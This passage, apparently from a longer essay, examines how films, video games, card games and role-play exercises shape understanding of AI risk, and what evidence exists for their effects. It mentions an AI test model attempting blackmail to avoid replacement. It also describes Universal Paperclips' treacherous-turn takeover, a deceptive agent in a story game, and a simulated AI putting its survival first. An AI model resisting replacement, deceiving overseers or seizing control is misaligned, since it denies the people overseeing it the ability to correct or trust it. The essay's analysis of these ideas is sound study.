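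The rest of the diary entry, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, is less dramatic. Reagan wrote that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war." Deterrence was already his policy. Two days after the broadcast, he told the public that the film contained nothing his administration didn't already know.

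Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe, and arms talks with the Soviet Union didn't resume for more than a year. He did speed up research on missile defence, but he had announced that programme eight months before the film.

Other frightening things happened that autumn. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in November they nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but there is little evidence that he would have decided differently without it.

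### WarGames and the 1984 directive

The evidence is much better for *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager uses his home computer to break into a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* recounts that four days later he described the plot at length to a White House meeting and asked whether something like it could really happen.

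General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had the question looked into. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, Reagan had his answer within a week: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In 1984, Reagan issued NSDD-145, which Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls the first White House policy directive on hacking. It demanded a coordinated effort to protect the government's communications and computers.

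The strongest link between the film and the directive is Donald Latham, a Pentagon official. Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyber war, reports that Vessey gave Reagan's question to Latham, who then became the directive's main author. Nobody has found a similar link between the screening of *The Day After* and a particular document.

There are two reasons for caution. First, most of the articles that tell this story rely on Kaplan's book, so they add little independent evidence. Second, specialists already knew the problem well when Reagan asked about it. *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, notes that the engineer Willis Ware, who advised the film's writers, had worried about network security for decades. Latham was a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which knew a great deal about breaking into communications.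 The government probably learned nothing new from the film, but it led the president to ask people who already understood the problem.

The directive also shows how little a film determines what happens next. It put the NSA in charge of securing computers nationwide, including private ones. Congress objected to giving a spy agency that role and passed a law overriding the directive. According to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*, legislators also watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on computer security, and a law against computer crime followed.

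None of this dealt with the film's other danger, which is that the military's computer nearly launches the missiles because it can't tell a game from a war. Reagan's officials worked on hacking because he had asked about the teenage hacker who starts the crisis.

### Biden, asteroids and weaker claims

The claim that a film influenced President Biden's AI policy rests mainly on one aide's remark. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, opened in July 2023, and Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI that October. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched the film at Camp David, and that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

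The film may have made Biden more eager to sign the order, but the order would probably have existed without it. The White House said in July, less than two weeks after the film opened, that it was already developing an order, and Reed didn't connect the film to anything in the order in his remark.

Another popular example is planetary defence, the effort to find and stop asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. The blogger skluug, who wants AI campaigners to make more use of *The Terminator*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how the field won political support. In Ord's account, people saw news of a comet hitting Jupiter, and then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made "quite a splash in the public consciousness". This coincided with support from both parties in Congress.

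The films coincided with funding for asteroid searches, but the timing doesn't show that they helped secure it. The comet hit Jupiter in 1994, so politicians had seen a real impact four years before either film came out. Scientists working with NASA had proposed a telescope survey in 1992. Asteroids also make an unusually easy case for funding, since astronomers can count them, calculate their orbits and say what a telescope would add. The films may have helped, but showing this would require records of legislators or officials citing them, or a change in funding that the earlier events can't explain. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

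### How campaigners use killer robots

Campaigners can also use a film's imagery for their own purposes. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) studied this in the campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons by interviewing leading advocates and observing campaign events. Such research can show how advocates use science fiction, but not whether it persuades the governments they lobby.

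The campaign kept some distance from Hollywood but also made use of it. It called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Carpenter cites a 2014 article on its website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". She also cites "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", published by Human Rights Watch. That title draws on the films' fame while presenting the danger as real. The risk is that a diplomat who wants to dismiss the subject can point to the words "science fiction".

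The Future of Life Institute made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell in 2017. It begins like a product launch, with a cheerful executive showing off a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. Later, swarms of these drones kill politicians and students.

The film is paced like a thriller but has no robot villain. Its drones have no wish to survive and never rebel, and the horror comes from how well they follow orders. Viewers can therefore see why a ban might help without believing in a conscious machine. But the film is about people misusing AI, so it does little to explain how they could lose control of it. And if Young and Carpenter are right that Americans dislike the weapons themselves, the film's imagery may add little to the case for a ban.

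### What carries over to AI

Tristan Harris hopes that *The AI Doc* will lead to political action by helping people understand the danger. *The Day After* is a discouraging precedent, because its audience understood the danger and still disagreed about what to do. But opinions on AI policy may be easier to change than opinions on nuclear weapons were in 1983, after nearly four decades of argument. Similarly, the personalised stories about satellites and science funding changed more minds on the less familiar of the two subjects.

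The biggest difference between nuclear war and AI as film subjects is what experts agree on. Before *The Day After* aired, Reagan's communications director said that "we all agree" a nuclear war would be horrible. Officials disputed how many people could survive one, but nobody doubted that the weapons existed or could destroy a city. The film could therefore leave the causes of its war vague and concentrate on the consequences. An AI film that did the same would skip the question experts dispute most, which is whether and how a system could escape control.

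Climate change is a closer comparison, but only in part. By 2004, scientists broadly agreed that people were warming the planet, but they did not agree about the sudden collapse in the film. Lowe and colleagues mention a survey on abrupt climate change in which several experts refused to give probabilities because they thought the science was too uncertain. Thomas Dietterich objected to the AI survey on similar grounds.

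*The Day After Tomorrow* exaggerated an uncertain part of climate science and left some viewers less sure of what scientists had established. An AI film could do the same. Someone who finds a robot uprising absurd might also dismiss the idea that an AI would resist being replaced, although in a test one has already tried blackmail to avoid it. To prevent this confusion, viewers in Norwich wanted a clear statement of what was likely and what was invented. For an AI film, that statement would have to include experts' disagreement about what is likely.

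*WarGames* suggests that a film might influence officials by prompting a question their staff can investigate quickly. After seeing the film, Reagan asked a question that his staff could investigate in a week, since they had computers and knew people who could break into them. Nobody can find out in a week whether a future superintelligence would wipe out humanity. But a president who had just seen a film about a rogue AI could ask whether the systems the government already uses would resist being switched off, which someone could test.

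## What do video games about AI risk teach, and what do players take away?

A game about AI can let the player make the fatal mistake, while a film shows somebody else making it. In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player is an AI that wipes out humanity to make more paperclips. In a modified version of the strategy game *Civilization V*, the player leads a country that can win by building a superintelligence, or lose to one along with everybody else. Players find out how these worlds work by experimenting, so they may learn more from the rules than from the story.

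### Arguments made through rules

In a chapter called *Procedural Rhetoric*, the games scholar Ian Bogost gave that name to arguments made through a game's rules, by what the rules reward, punish or make impossible. His first example is *Tenure*, a 1975 computer program for new teachers, in which the player has to get through a year at a secondary school and earn a contract for the next. When Bogost played, a good student kept arriving late because the maths teacher held his class past the bell. Bogost could confront the teacher and start gossip in the teachers' lounge, complain to the principal and look indecisive, or leave the student to sort it out and take the punishment. Players discover that school politics affect teaching because they can't avoid the politics, so the program never has to state it.

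A game's rules can also mislead players without stating anything false. Anderson, Karzmark and Wardrip-Fruin (2019), in *The Psychological Reality of Procedural Rhetoric*, discuss the city-management game *SimCity*. Its simulation links crime to policing, but doesn't link deaths from crime to access to weapons. A player who masters that model might apply it to a real city and overlook guns, without ever having heard an argument that guns don't matter.

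### Universal Paperclips: playing the optimiser

Frank Lantz, a professor at New York University, took the idea for *Universal Paperclips* from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The game is almost entirely text, numbers and buttons. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, two million people have played it. That is roughly 19 times the estimated cinema audience of *The AI Doc*, though the game is free to play in a browser.

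| Stage | What the player does | What people are for |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Makes paperclips one click at a time, buys wire and sets a price | Customers |
| Company | Buys machines that make clips automatically, plays the stock market and adds computing power | Customers, and supervisors whose trust limits the AI's computing power |
| Earth | Takes control of the world, then builds drones and factories that turn the planet into wire | Raw material |
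| Space | Launches probes that copy themselves until they have used up the universe | Nothing |

In the second stage, the player can earn more trust by solving people's problems. Curing male baldness earns 20 points of trust and takes less computing than achieving world peace, which earns 12. A player who is trying to win will do both to get more computing power, so the AI ends war, but only because peace is useful to it at the time.

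Then the player releases the HypnoDrones. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes the game's description of them as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors" and explains that they put the world under the AI's complete control. Eliezer Yudkowsky liked that the AI builds the drones but doesn't release them until it is ready, so there is no long war with humanity. This is the treacherous turn that Max explains in *Writing Doom*, except that the player carries it out. It may not feel like treachery to the player, because the drones are just the next upgrade on the list.

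After that, money and customers stop mattering. 50 Years of Text Games describes a player who, at one point in the Earth stage, is making 1.3 quadrillion clips a second and has 2,296 drones gathering matter. The game ends at about 30 septendecillion paperclips (a three followed by 55 zeros), when there is nothing left to make them from.

In space, the AI faces a version of its makers' problem. Probes work better when the player gives them more independence, but they also become more likely to abandon the mission, which the game calls "value drift". In the same player's game, 2,385 launched probes had 77.6 octillion descendants, about 8% of which had been lost to value drift. The drifted probes eventually attack. A player who thought the human supervisors were foolish to trust a powerful machine may by now be doing much the same with the probes, because it is the fastest way to make paperclips.

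Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, describes *Universal Paperclips* as a way to experience the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Many people find it absurd that something brilliant would care only about paperclips. Lantz wanted players to notice that they were evidence for the thesis, because they are intelligent and had just spent hours doggedly pursuing a bigger number.

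The comparison between the player and the AI is limited, because players have other goals and eventually close the browser. The game shows that an intelligent being can get absorbed in a pointless task, but not that developers would build an AI with no other goals or fail to notice that they had. The supervisors in the game grant the AI trust without ever putting it through a serious safety test, so the rules don't include Yann LeCun's gradual testing.

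Players have also drawn other lessons from the game. A critic quoted in 50 Years of Text Games saw a parallel with capitalism, which also subordinates everything to a number that has to grow. Rhizome's writer felt less like the AI than like an amateur researcher who had lent a captive AI some processing power. Vice describes a player who got choked up and asked a friend "Hold my hand?" as the last of the universe ran out.

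*Universal Paperclips* is a clicker game, and players may be hooked more by the genre than by Bostrom's thought experiment. *Cookie Clicker*, which is about baking cookies rather than AI, is just as hard to put down. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* argues that such games lead people to think like a machine, and compares them with slot machines. Players can also enjoy a game's rules and ignore its point, as Bogost found when *Cow Clicker*, his 2010 parody of addictive Facebook games, became a hit. In that game, people could click on a cow once every six hours.

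### A Civilization game that everyone can lose

In January 2018, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a mod, or add-on, for *Civilization V*. Players of *Civilization* lead a country from ancient times into the future, and one way to win is to launch a spaceship to another star. The mod replaces the spaceship launch with a race to build a superintelligence.

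Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* describes the mod's rules. Research centres earn their owner points towards victory, but every centre also adds to a risk counter shared by all countries. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but players unlock them long after research centres. Players can also develop military AI, which gives them an advantage in war but adds a lot of risk.

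Suppose four countries are in the race. The limit of 800 comes from the mod, but the other numbers in this example are made up. Each research centre adds one point a turn to its owner's research and one to the shared risk, while each safety centre cancels one point of risk a turn. The first country to reach 300 research points wins.

| Your research centres | Each rival's | Safety centres in the world | Risk added per turn | What happens |
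|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | Everyone loses on turn 50, with 200 research points each |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 | You win on turn 38, with the counter at 760 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | Everyone loses on turn 25, with 200 research points each |
| 8 | 8 | 11 | 21 | All four countries finish on turn 38, with the counter at 798 |

A player who doubles their research wins the game if nobody else does the same, but if everybody does, the disaster comes 25 turns sooner. Eleven safety centres would save all four countries, but each country would rather the others paid for them. Shahar Avin, who managed the project, told The Verge that investing in safety is "in some sense altruistic". The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod* reports that players can also pay smaller city states to build safety labs. Avin was surprised by how hard the risk was to manage for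 a player stuck between two aggressive neighbours, because the wars used up the money.

The mod's lessons depend on the player having rivals who can keep up. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer played on a middling difficulty setting, got far ahead of the other countries and waited until safety centres were available. The reviewer wasn't tempted by military AI either, and never encountered the mod's warning about races. A player with no other source of information could have concluded from such a game that a sensible leader has plenty of time.

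The reviewer also objected that players always know exactly how close they are to disaster, when a large part of the real danger is that nobody does. *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a blog post by Mike Cook, a researcher who built an AI that designs games. Cook objected that the rogue AI always arrives unless players prevent it, with no element of chance. He worried that players would take this more seriously because the game came from Cambridge.

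Cook is right that the mod's rules favor one side of the debate. Superintelligence is always possible, which excludes Melanie Mitchell's view that it is too distant to worry about, and it is always fatal if the counter fills. The game could fix both complaints by secretly drawing a new limit for the counter each time, and sometimes setting none. Players would have to decide how much to spend on a danger that might not exist, as governments do. A pessimist and an optimist could each set the odds they believe in and see whether their strategy changed. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer concedes that a long game that could end without warning doesn't sound like much fun.

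Players can easily miss the mod's explanations of its ideas. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* notes that one of the technologies they can research is called "Orthogonality Thesis". A player can acquire it without learning what it means. The explanations are in the game's built-in encyclopedia, but Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer, who already knew and cared about the subject, found those entries only after finishing.

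Avin accepted that the mod might spread fear. But he told MIT Technology Review, in *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, that players see the risk and also "the range of tools at their disposal to mitigate it". The audience of *The Terminator*, by contrast, can't do anything about the risk. Civic Tech Field Guide's summary of a talk by Avin is the only account of how testers reacted, and it describes the responses of a closed group as mixed.

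### Persuading a chief executive out loud

In CivAI's *We Need to Talk*, players speak to AI characters and try to persuade them to make the right decision. The main story, the Orion Project, is about people losing control of a superhuman AI. In the fourth episode, the player talks to Eric, the head of BrainAI, who has realised that Orion might be dangerous. He could pause its development, but that would upset his board and help his competitors, and he wants to be in charge of what he considers humanity's greatest achievement.

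This is the same race as in the *Civilization* mod, but now the player has to make arguments that might slow it down. Film audiences and players of *Universal Paperclips* don't have to argue for anything. With players' permission, CivAI could use recordings of these conversations to compare what they say in the first and last episodes, which could show whether they learn the arguments.

Players would learn only one side of the dispute from Eric, because he already accepts that Orion might be dangerous and carries on out of ambition and commercial pressure. LeCun would argue that the danger is manageable. A player who wins the argument with Eric has practised overcoming his conflict of interest but still has no answer to a sceptic.

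CivAI also wants players to feel how capable AI already is. Its characters laugh, cry, whisper and yell, and they can answer every argument. Players hear a real system do this, which is better evidence of what AI can do than an actor playing a robot. But CivAI made the characters behave as though they had goals, and a player who hears one plead for money might conclude that chatbots secretly want things.

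### Two games about working in AI

*Artificial Superintelligence* also puts the player in charge of an AI company, with much simpler controls. Gamezebo's *Artificial Superintelligence Review* explains that the game opens with the player's AI destroying humanity, then moves through a series of alternate universes where the player can try to do better. The player makes each decision by swiping left or right. Four bars show the support of employees, investors, the government and the technology press, and the game ends if any of them gets too low or too high.

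None of the four bars measures whether the AI is safe, so the player gets constant feedback on the company's survival but not on the world's. This illustrates the incentives more clearly than anything in Eric's dialogue. Players can also see how much a decision will move each bar but not in which direction, which gives them some of the uncertainty that the *Civilization* mod lacks. Gamezebo's reviewer thought this didn't work very well because some of the results make no sense. Players can't learn much about difficult decisions if the outcomes seem arbitrary.

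*AI Guardians*, by the AI ethicist Nell Watson, covers both present and future harms. In this interactive story, which is unfinished but free to play, the player takes eight roles in and around a fictional technology company. A data scientist finds bias in training data and must decide whether to blow the whistle. Someone in human resources screens applicants with a biased AI, and a "safety wrangler" investigates an AI agent that has learned to deceive people. Decisions in one role change what happens in the others, and players who finish the seven main roles see the combined effect.

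In *AI Guardians*, bias and loss of control are problems in the same company, and carelessness about one can make the other worse. Critics of extinction warnings often treat the two as competing for attention. The game's claim is also contestable, but few films make it. The game explains more than 150 terms as they come up in the dialogue. Watson offers it to teachers with a discussion guide, and a class that plays it would be a good place to test what people learn.

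### Do players notice the argument?

Anderson and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first psychological test of procedural rhetoric. They asked 43 students to play three short games, none of them about AI, in varying order.

In *September 12th*, the player can drop bombs on a town where terrorists live among civilians. Each bomb lands after a delay and inevitably kills civilians, and some of their mourners become terrorists. The opening text describes the game as a simple model of the war on terror.

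*LIM* has almost no words. The player steers a multicoloured block through a maze of other blocks, which attack anything different. Holding down a key makes the block blend in but slows it down, and after a while the screen shakes and the block can't move. Critics see it as a game about the strain of hiding who you are, particularly for queer people. The third game, *Threes JS*, is a number puzzle with no message, which the researchers included for comparison.

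| | *September 12th* | *LIM* | *Threes JS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who thought it made an argument | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Most common account of the argument | Fighting terrorism kills civilians (59%) | People need to blend in, or benefit from it (44%) | – |
| Related attitude, before and after | Willingness to excuse harm in fighting terrorism fell from 2.90 to 2.41 | Opposition to conformity stayed at 3.69 | – |

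Most players noticed that *LIM* was making an argument, but many took it to mean almost the opposite of what the critics did. Only 16% of their descriptions mentioned a message in favour of individuality. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players may have needed the explanations that usually accompany the game. If so, the makers of the *Civilization* mod took a risk by leaving their explanations in an encyclopedia. The need for explanations would also help explain why *Universal Paperclips* players disagree about whether the game is about AI or capitalism.

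The change in attitudes after *September 12th* is weaker evidence because it comes from a pre/post survey with no comparison group. The students also rated the game as the most biased of the three, so some may have worked out which answers the researchers expected. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the session.

Players might also learn from rules without realising it. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people used a fan to control a ball held between two elastic bands, then managed a city's population by choosing when to advertise. The two tasks looked nothing alike but followed the same hidden rules. People needed fewer attempts at the second task when its goal matched that of the first, whether or not they had noticed the similarity. In the same way, someone who plays the *Civilization* mod might come to expect safety research to lag behind without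 being able to say why. They could learn a wrong expectation just as easily.

### A thousand players and ten interviews

One developer spent a year on a game intended to spread the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The game got good reviews, but only about a thousand people played the main part of it. The developer interviewed ten reviewers, and none reported any change in their thinking or behaviour. The developer concluded that an article would have conveyed the message with far fewer resources.

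The small audience is a serious problem for anyone planning such a game, since hundreds of new games appear online every day. But the ten interviews are weak evidence about whether games can change minds. If the game had influenced 100 out of 1,000 players, ten random interviews would still have a 35% chance of including none of them. The interviewees weren't a random sample, and reviewers may play differently from everyone else. Interviewees could also report only the changes they had noticed.

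The developer's own experience suggests otherwise. *Final Fantasy VII* and *Metal Gear Solid*, two hugely popular games about war and hardship, had made the developer care more about other people's welfare, though the interest stayed vague until effective altruism gave it a direction. A single interview soon after the developer played them would probably have missed this effect too. This is only one person's memory, but it suggests that researchers should follow players for years and ask what they did next.

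### Could the experts be the opponents?

None of these games depicts the dispute between experts. Eric is a businessman, the leaders in *Civilization* are rival heads of state, and the AI in *Universal Paperclips* meets nobody who can argue with it. Avin's survey of ways to explore the future of AI discusses several video games, but none has researchers as opponents. Such a game may well exist, given how many small games come out, but the closest thing to a proposal for one here is Stephen Arnold's joke about AI experts fighting in a video-game world.

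In a fighting game like the one in the joke, each player picks a character with special moves and tries to empty the other's health bar. Designers usually try to make the characters equally strong so that the better player wins. If LeCun beat Yudkowsky in half of all matches, the game would be well designed, but it would also suggest a false balance between their views. Players would learn which button produces the Treacherous Turn and how much damage it does, and a few might look up the name afterwards. One commenter in the MetaFilter discussion had never heard of the Khmer empire before playing *Civilization*.

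A game that rewarded understanding would need to give points for something other than winning the argument:

| Rule | What a player has to know |
|---|---|
| Restate your opponent's view so that someone who holds it would accept your version | The best argument on the other side |
| Name a finding that would change your character's mind | What the disagreement depends on |
| Guess how many AI researchers share a view, and lose a point for each percentage point of error | How expert opinion is spread |
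| Swap characters halfway through | Both cases |

In one round, a pessimist might bring up the treacherous turn. The player on LeCun's side would get no points for calling it science fiction. To score, they would have to challenge the idea that there is only one chance to get AI right, then say what would show that gradual testing had failed. Both players might next guess what percentage of researchers in the 2023 survey gave a catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance. The true figure was at most 51%, so a guess of 90% would lose at least 39 points.

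A computer can easily mark the guesses, but somebody has to judge whether a player has restated an argument fairly. A language model could do this, since CivAI's characters already respond to whatever players say, but it might give fluent players too much credit. Invented experts would be safer than real ones, who might object to the lines a designer gave them. The best judge would be a person who holds the view and can correct the player, which is easier to arrange when the players are sitting at the same table.

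## What do card games and tabletop role-play add?

The expert profile cards compared earlier give information to one reader at a time. The cards in a discussion game contain much less, because their designers want players to talk to one another. Most discussion games about AI deal with accidents, bias and privacy rather than extinction. Tabletop exercises, in which teams act as governments or companies in a scenario, come closer to addressing existential risk, but they take hours and need someone to run them.

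### A card game about what could go wrong

Nikolas Martelaro and Wendy Ju based *What Could Go Wrong?* on party games such as *Cards Against Humanity*. A round has four steps:

1. The group draws a prompt card with an automated technology on it, such as autonomous food delivery.
2. Every player except one chooses a response card. It may name a type of user ("blind user"), an event ("random crashes") or an unusual circumstance ("locusts").
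3. The remaining player, called the Card Czar, leads a discussion of what could go wrong when the cards are combined.
4. When the group is ready to move on, the Czar picks a winning card.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) watched 16 people play the game in four existing teams. Three teams came from two multinational companies, and the fourth was a group of activists concerned with policing and prison technology. Each team played for 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with their usual conversations about AI ethics.

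At work, the company employees often kept quiet about problems that seemed out of "scope", meaning their team could do nothing about them. One had heard that she was "too negative". During the game, a player brought up worker exploitation and the surveillance software on company laptops, and said she wouldn't do so in front of managers. In another team, the "random crashes" card prompted a man to mention that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his colleagues, even though they also built physical systems and often discussed safety with him.

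Players spoke freely because nothing depended on what they said. One pointed out that the conversation wouldn't affect his next pay cheque. But this also made the conversation hard to use afterwards. A player who had been to other training sessions based on invented cases said people became defensive as soon as they started discussing their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games like this are unlikely to change a product directly, though they may help people find allies. An employee with Jacob Coxon's fears could at least learn which colleagues share them.

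The evidence that the game creates openness is better than the evidence that it changes nothing. The researchers heard the conversations themselves, but they didn't follow the teams' products over the next few months, so they relied on what players said about their workplaces to conclude that nothing changed. The study was also small and had no comparison group. Martelaro was both a designer of the game and one of the researchers, so he had little reason to play down its effects.

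### Ranking risks, writing reviews and winning arguments

Other card games reward different skills:

| Game | What players do | What helps them do it well |
|---|---|---|
| *What Could Go Wrong?* | Combine a technology with an unexpected user or event | Imagination |
| Moral-IT deck | Sort and rank a technology's risks | Reasons for putting one risk above another |
| *Judgment Call* | Write product reviews as imagined users | A sense of how a product affects other people |
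| *Quartet* | Collect sets of four cards on themes such as privacy | Remembering who has which card |
| *Ethica ex Machina* | Complete sentences about AI with absurd phrases | A sense of humour |
| *Debatable* | Argue for a position and try to win a vote | Persuasive speaking |

Players with the Moral-IT deck have to rank risks, whereas people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate every danger equally high. If one player puts biased hiring at the top and another puts loss of control there, they have to explain why. The first may think loss of control is unlikely, while the second thinks even a small chance of it outweighs everything else.

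In *Judgment Call*, which draws on Microsoft's ethical principles, a player might review a companion chatbot as the father of a lonely teenager. The game's designers argue that fiction makes awkward conversations easier because nobody is accusing a real team of causing real harm. Widder and colleagues agree that games can make room for such conversations, but say it is still unknown how they would prevent harm. Reviews also suit harms that leave people able to complain, so the format is less useful for discussing extinction.

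*Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a university course on the ethics of language technology, for which students made the last three games in the table. Teenagers successfully played *Quartet* at a public science event in Groningen in September 2025. Players learn that privacy and bias are topics in AI ethics, but they can win without knowing what anybody thinks about either. In *Ethica ex Machina*, a player might answer the question "What data took down Gemini?" with "Will Smith eating spaghetti". The students supplied a glossary and a leaflet on the themes, with a warning not to treat the game as an authority. As with the encyclopedia in the *Civilization* mod, players can enjoy the game without opening them.

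*Debatable* most resembles the dispute between AI experts. Players argue for an assigned or chosen position, whatever they believe, and then vote on who was most convincing. Nissim and colleagues think a game about rhetoric rather than factual correctness suits a field with few definite truths. That is reasonable for a question such as who should be responsible when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The game would work badly for a question such as how many AI researchers expect a catastrophe, because a confident player could win with a false number. The group could fix this by looking up the facts before voting.

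The people who make these games may learn the most from them. Nissim and colleagues cite research showing that people learn something better by preparing to teach it than by just studying it. One of their students reported learning more from a presentation they had prepared for a school than from three years of the degree. A teacher with one afternoon might therefore do better to have a class write a card game about AI risk than play one. Nobody has measured what players of the three student games learned.

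### How Intelligence Rising works

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-play game about a race to build advanced AI. Shahar Avin, who also managed the *Civilization* mod, developed it with researchers at several universities. They started with free-form role-play in 2017 and wrote the first structured version in 2019. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an early version for eight players, two to a team:

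| Team | Roles |
|---|---|
| United States | President and secretary of defense |
| China | President and minister of national defense |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | Chief executive and head of the AI lab |
| Tencent, a Chinese technology company | Chief executive and head of the AI lab |

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek as more recent choices for the companies. A turn goes roughly like this:

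1. The teams negotiate. A president might offer a company money in return for access to its research.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. It can try almost anything, including a treaty, a tax, espionage or poaching a rival's staff.
3. Each team divides its limited supply of AI "talent" between research and products, in public or in secret. A technology tree shows which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt the next.
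4. The players roll dice to see which projects succeed, with one die for each unit of talent.
5. The facilitator decides what happens as a result of everybody's actions and describes the new state of the world.

Each team also has a budget and scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which affect what its actions can achieve. The limit of two actions also forces players to choose what to attend to. For example, a president who uses both on spying has none left for a safety agreement.

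Early versions of the game kept a score for "world chaos", meaning instability and other side effects of AI. Later versions added "concerns" about the harm AI might do, and then a policy tree, which organises policies much as the technology tree organises research.

The dice give players a reason to race. Suppose that a project succeeds if any of its dice shows a six, which is an invented rule, and that two companies are both trying to build AGI. Each has four units of talent:

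| Your dice on AGI | Your rival's dice on AGI | Your chance of success each turn | Chance that you get there first or in the same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 46% |
| 2 | 2 | 31% | 59% |

If only one company moves two dice to safety work, it gives up much of its chance of keeping pace. If both do, each loses less ground, and the project takes longer on average, which leaves more time for safety work. Players can notice this without knowing any game theory, but to cooperate they have to trust each other, because neither can see the other's secret research.

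In tabletop role-play, the facilitator influences the outcome more than the dice do. A computer game can only respond in ways its programmers planned for, while a facilitator can rule on an idea nobody has had before. These rulings depend on what the facilitator thinks the world is like. One of the early free-form games ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and newspaper reports that somebody had built AGI. The reports' sources were 25% to 75% confident that it was safe.

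After the last turn, the facilitator reveals any remaining secrets. Players discuss how well they did, what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. This lets them challenge the game's assumptions, which film viewers rarely get to do with a director.

### What 43 games taught the people who ran them

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. Outside conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players. According to the article's preprint (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), at least 39 of the games included some players with relevant expertise. It leaves out the games that used the policy tree.

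The article reports what three senior facilitators had learned, drawing on questioning led by a specialist in such interviews. The facilitators found that races destabilised the game's world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated agreements but had trouble making them robust. Weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

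In their earlier article, Avin and colleagues report that cooperation was easier if it began early or if players saw a common threat, such as a major accident. In almost every game, players put all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already proved dangerous.

These lessons come from people who ran the game, some of whom had also designed it. The lessons partly reflect the game's rules, which convey an argument about AI, as a video game's rules do. The designers made talent scarce to create competition, so it isn't surprising that players competed. They also compressed the timeline, partly to make the game more dramatic. Avin and colleagues say that facilitators point out this bias in every debrief. One stated aim of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and a facilitator with that aim may remember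 the disasters better than the dull games.

The players' choices are somewhat better evidence than the outcomes, because no rule forced them to keep unlocking technologies after an accident. But showing players locked technologies encourages them to unlock more, just as *Universal Paperclips* encourages them to make more paperclips. A real chief executive would also have shareholders, employees and a reputation to consider, and might be more cautious or more reckless than a visitor playing one for an afternoon.

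A fairer test would change the rules and see which lessons still hold. The facilitators could run some games in which AI progresses slowly, or in which gradual testing catches most problems, as Yann LeCun expects. If players still raced and their agreements still collapsed, the result would be better evidence of how people behave, because it would depend less on the designers' assumptions.

In 2020, Avin and colleagues reported that players' satisfaction appeared high and that most wanted to play again. This shows that the game held their attention, but not what they learned from it. The 2025 article says that evaluations of participants are forthcoming, but they don't seem to have been published yet.

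### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project runs another exercise, based on its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*. In that forecast, AI systems become so useful for AI research that they help produce superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players, including people playing a US president and a chief of staff, and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

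Steven Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. The dice gave him an AI that would choose its own survival over doing right by people if it had to pick one, though it wasn't evil.

This makes Adler's AI more like Skynet than like the system that looks for antibiotics. But the dice can represent an unlikely catastrophe, which is hard to do in a film. With a 20-sided die, a group could make the AI dangerous only on a roll of one. That 5% chance matches the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though the survey figure also covers dangers that don't come from an AI's values. A pessimist could ask for worse odds, and the players would then have to discuss why.

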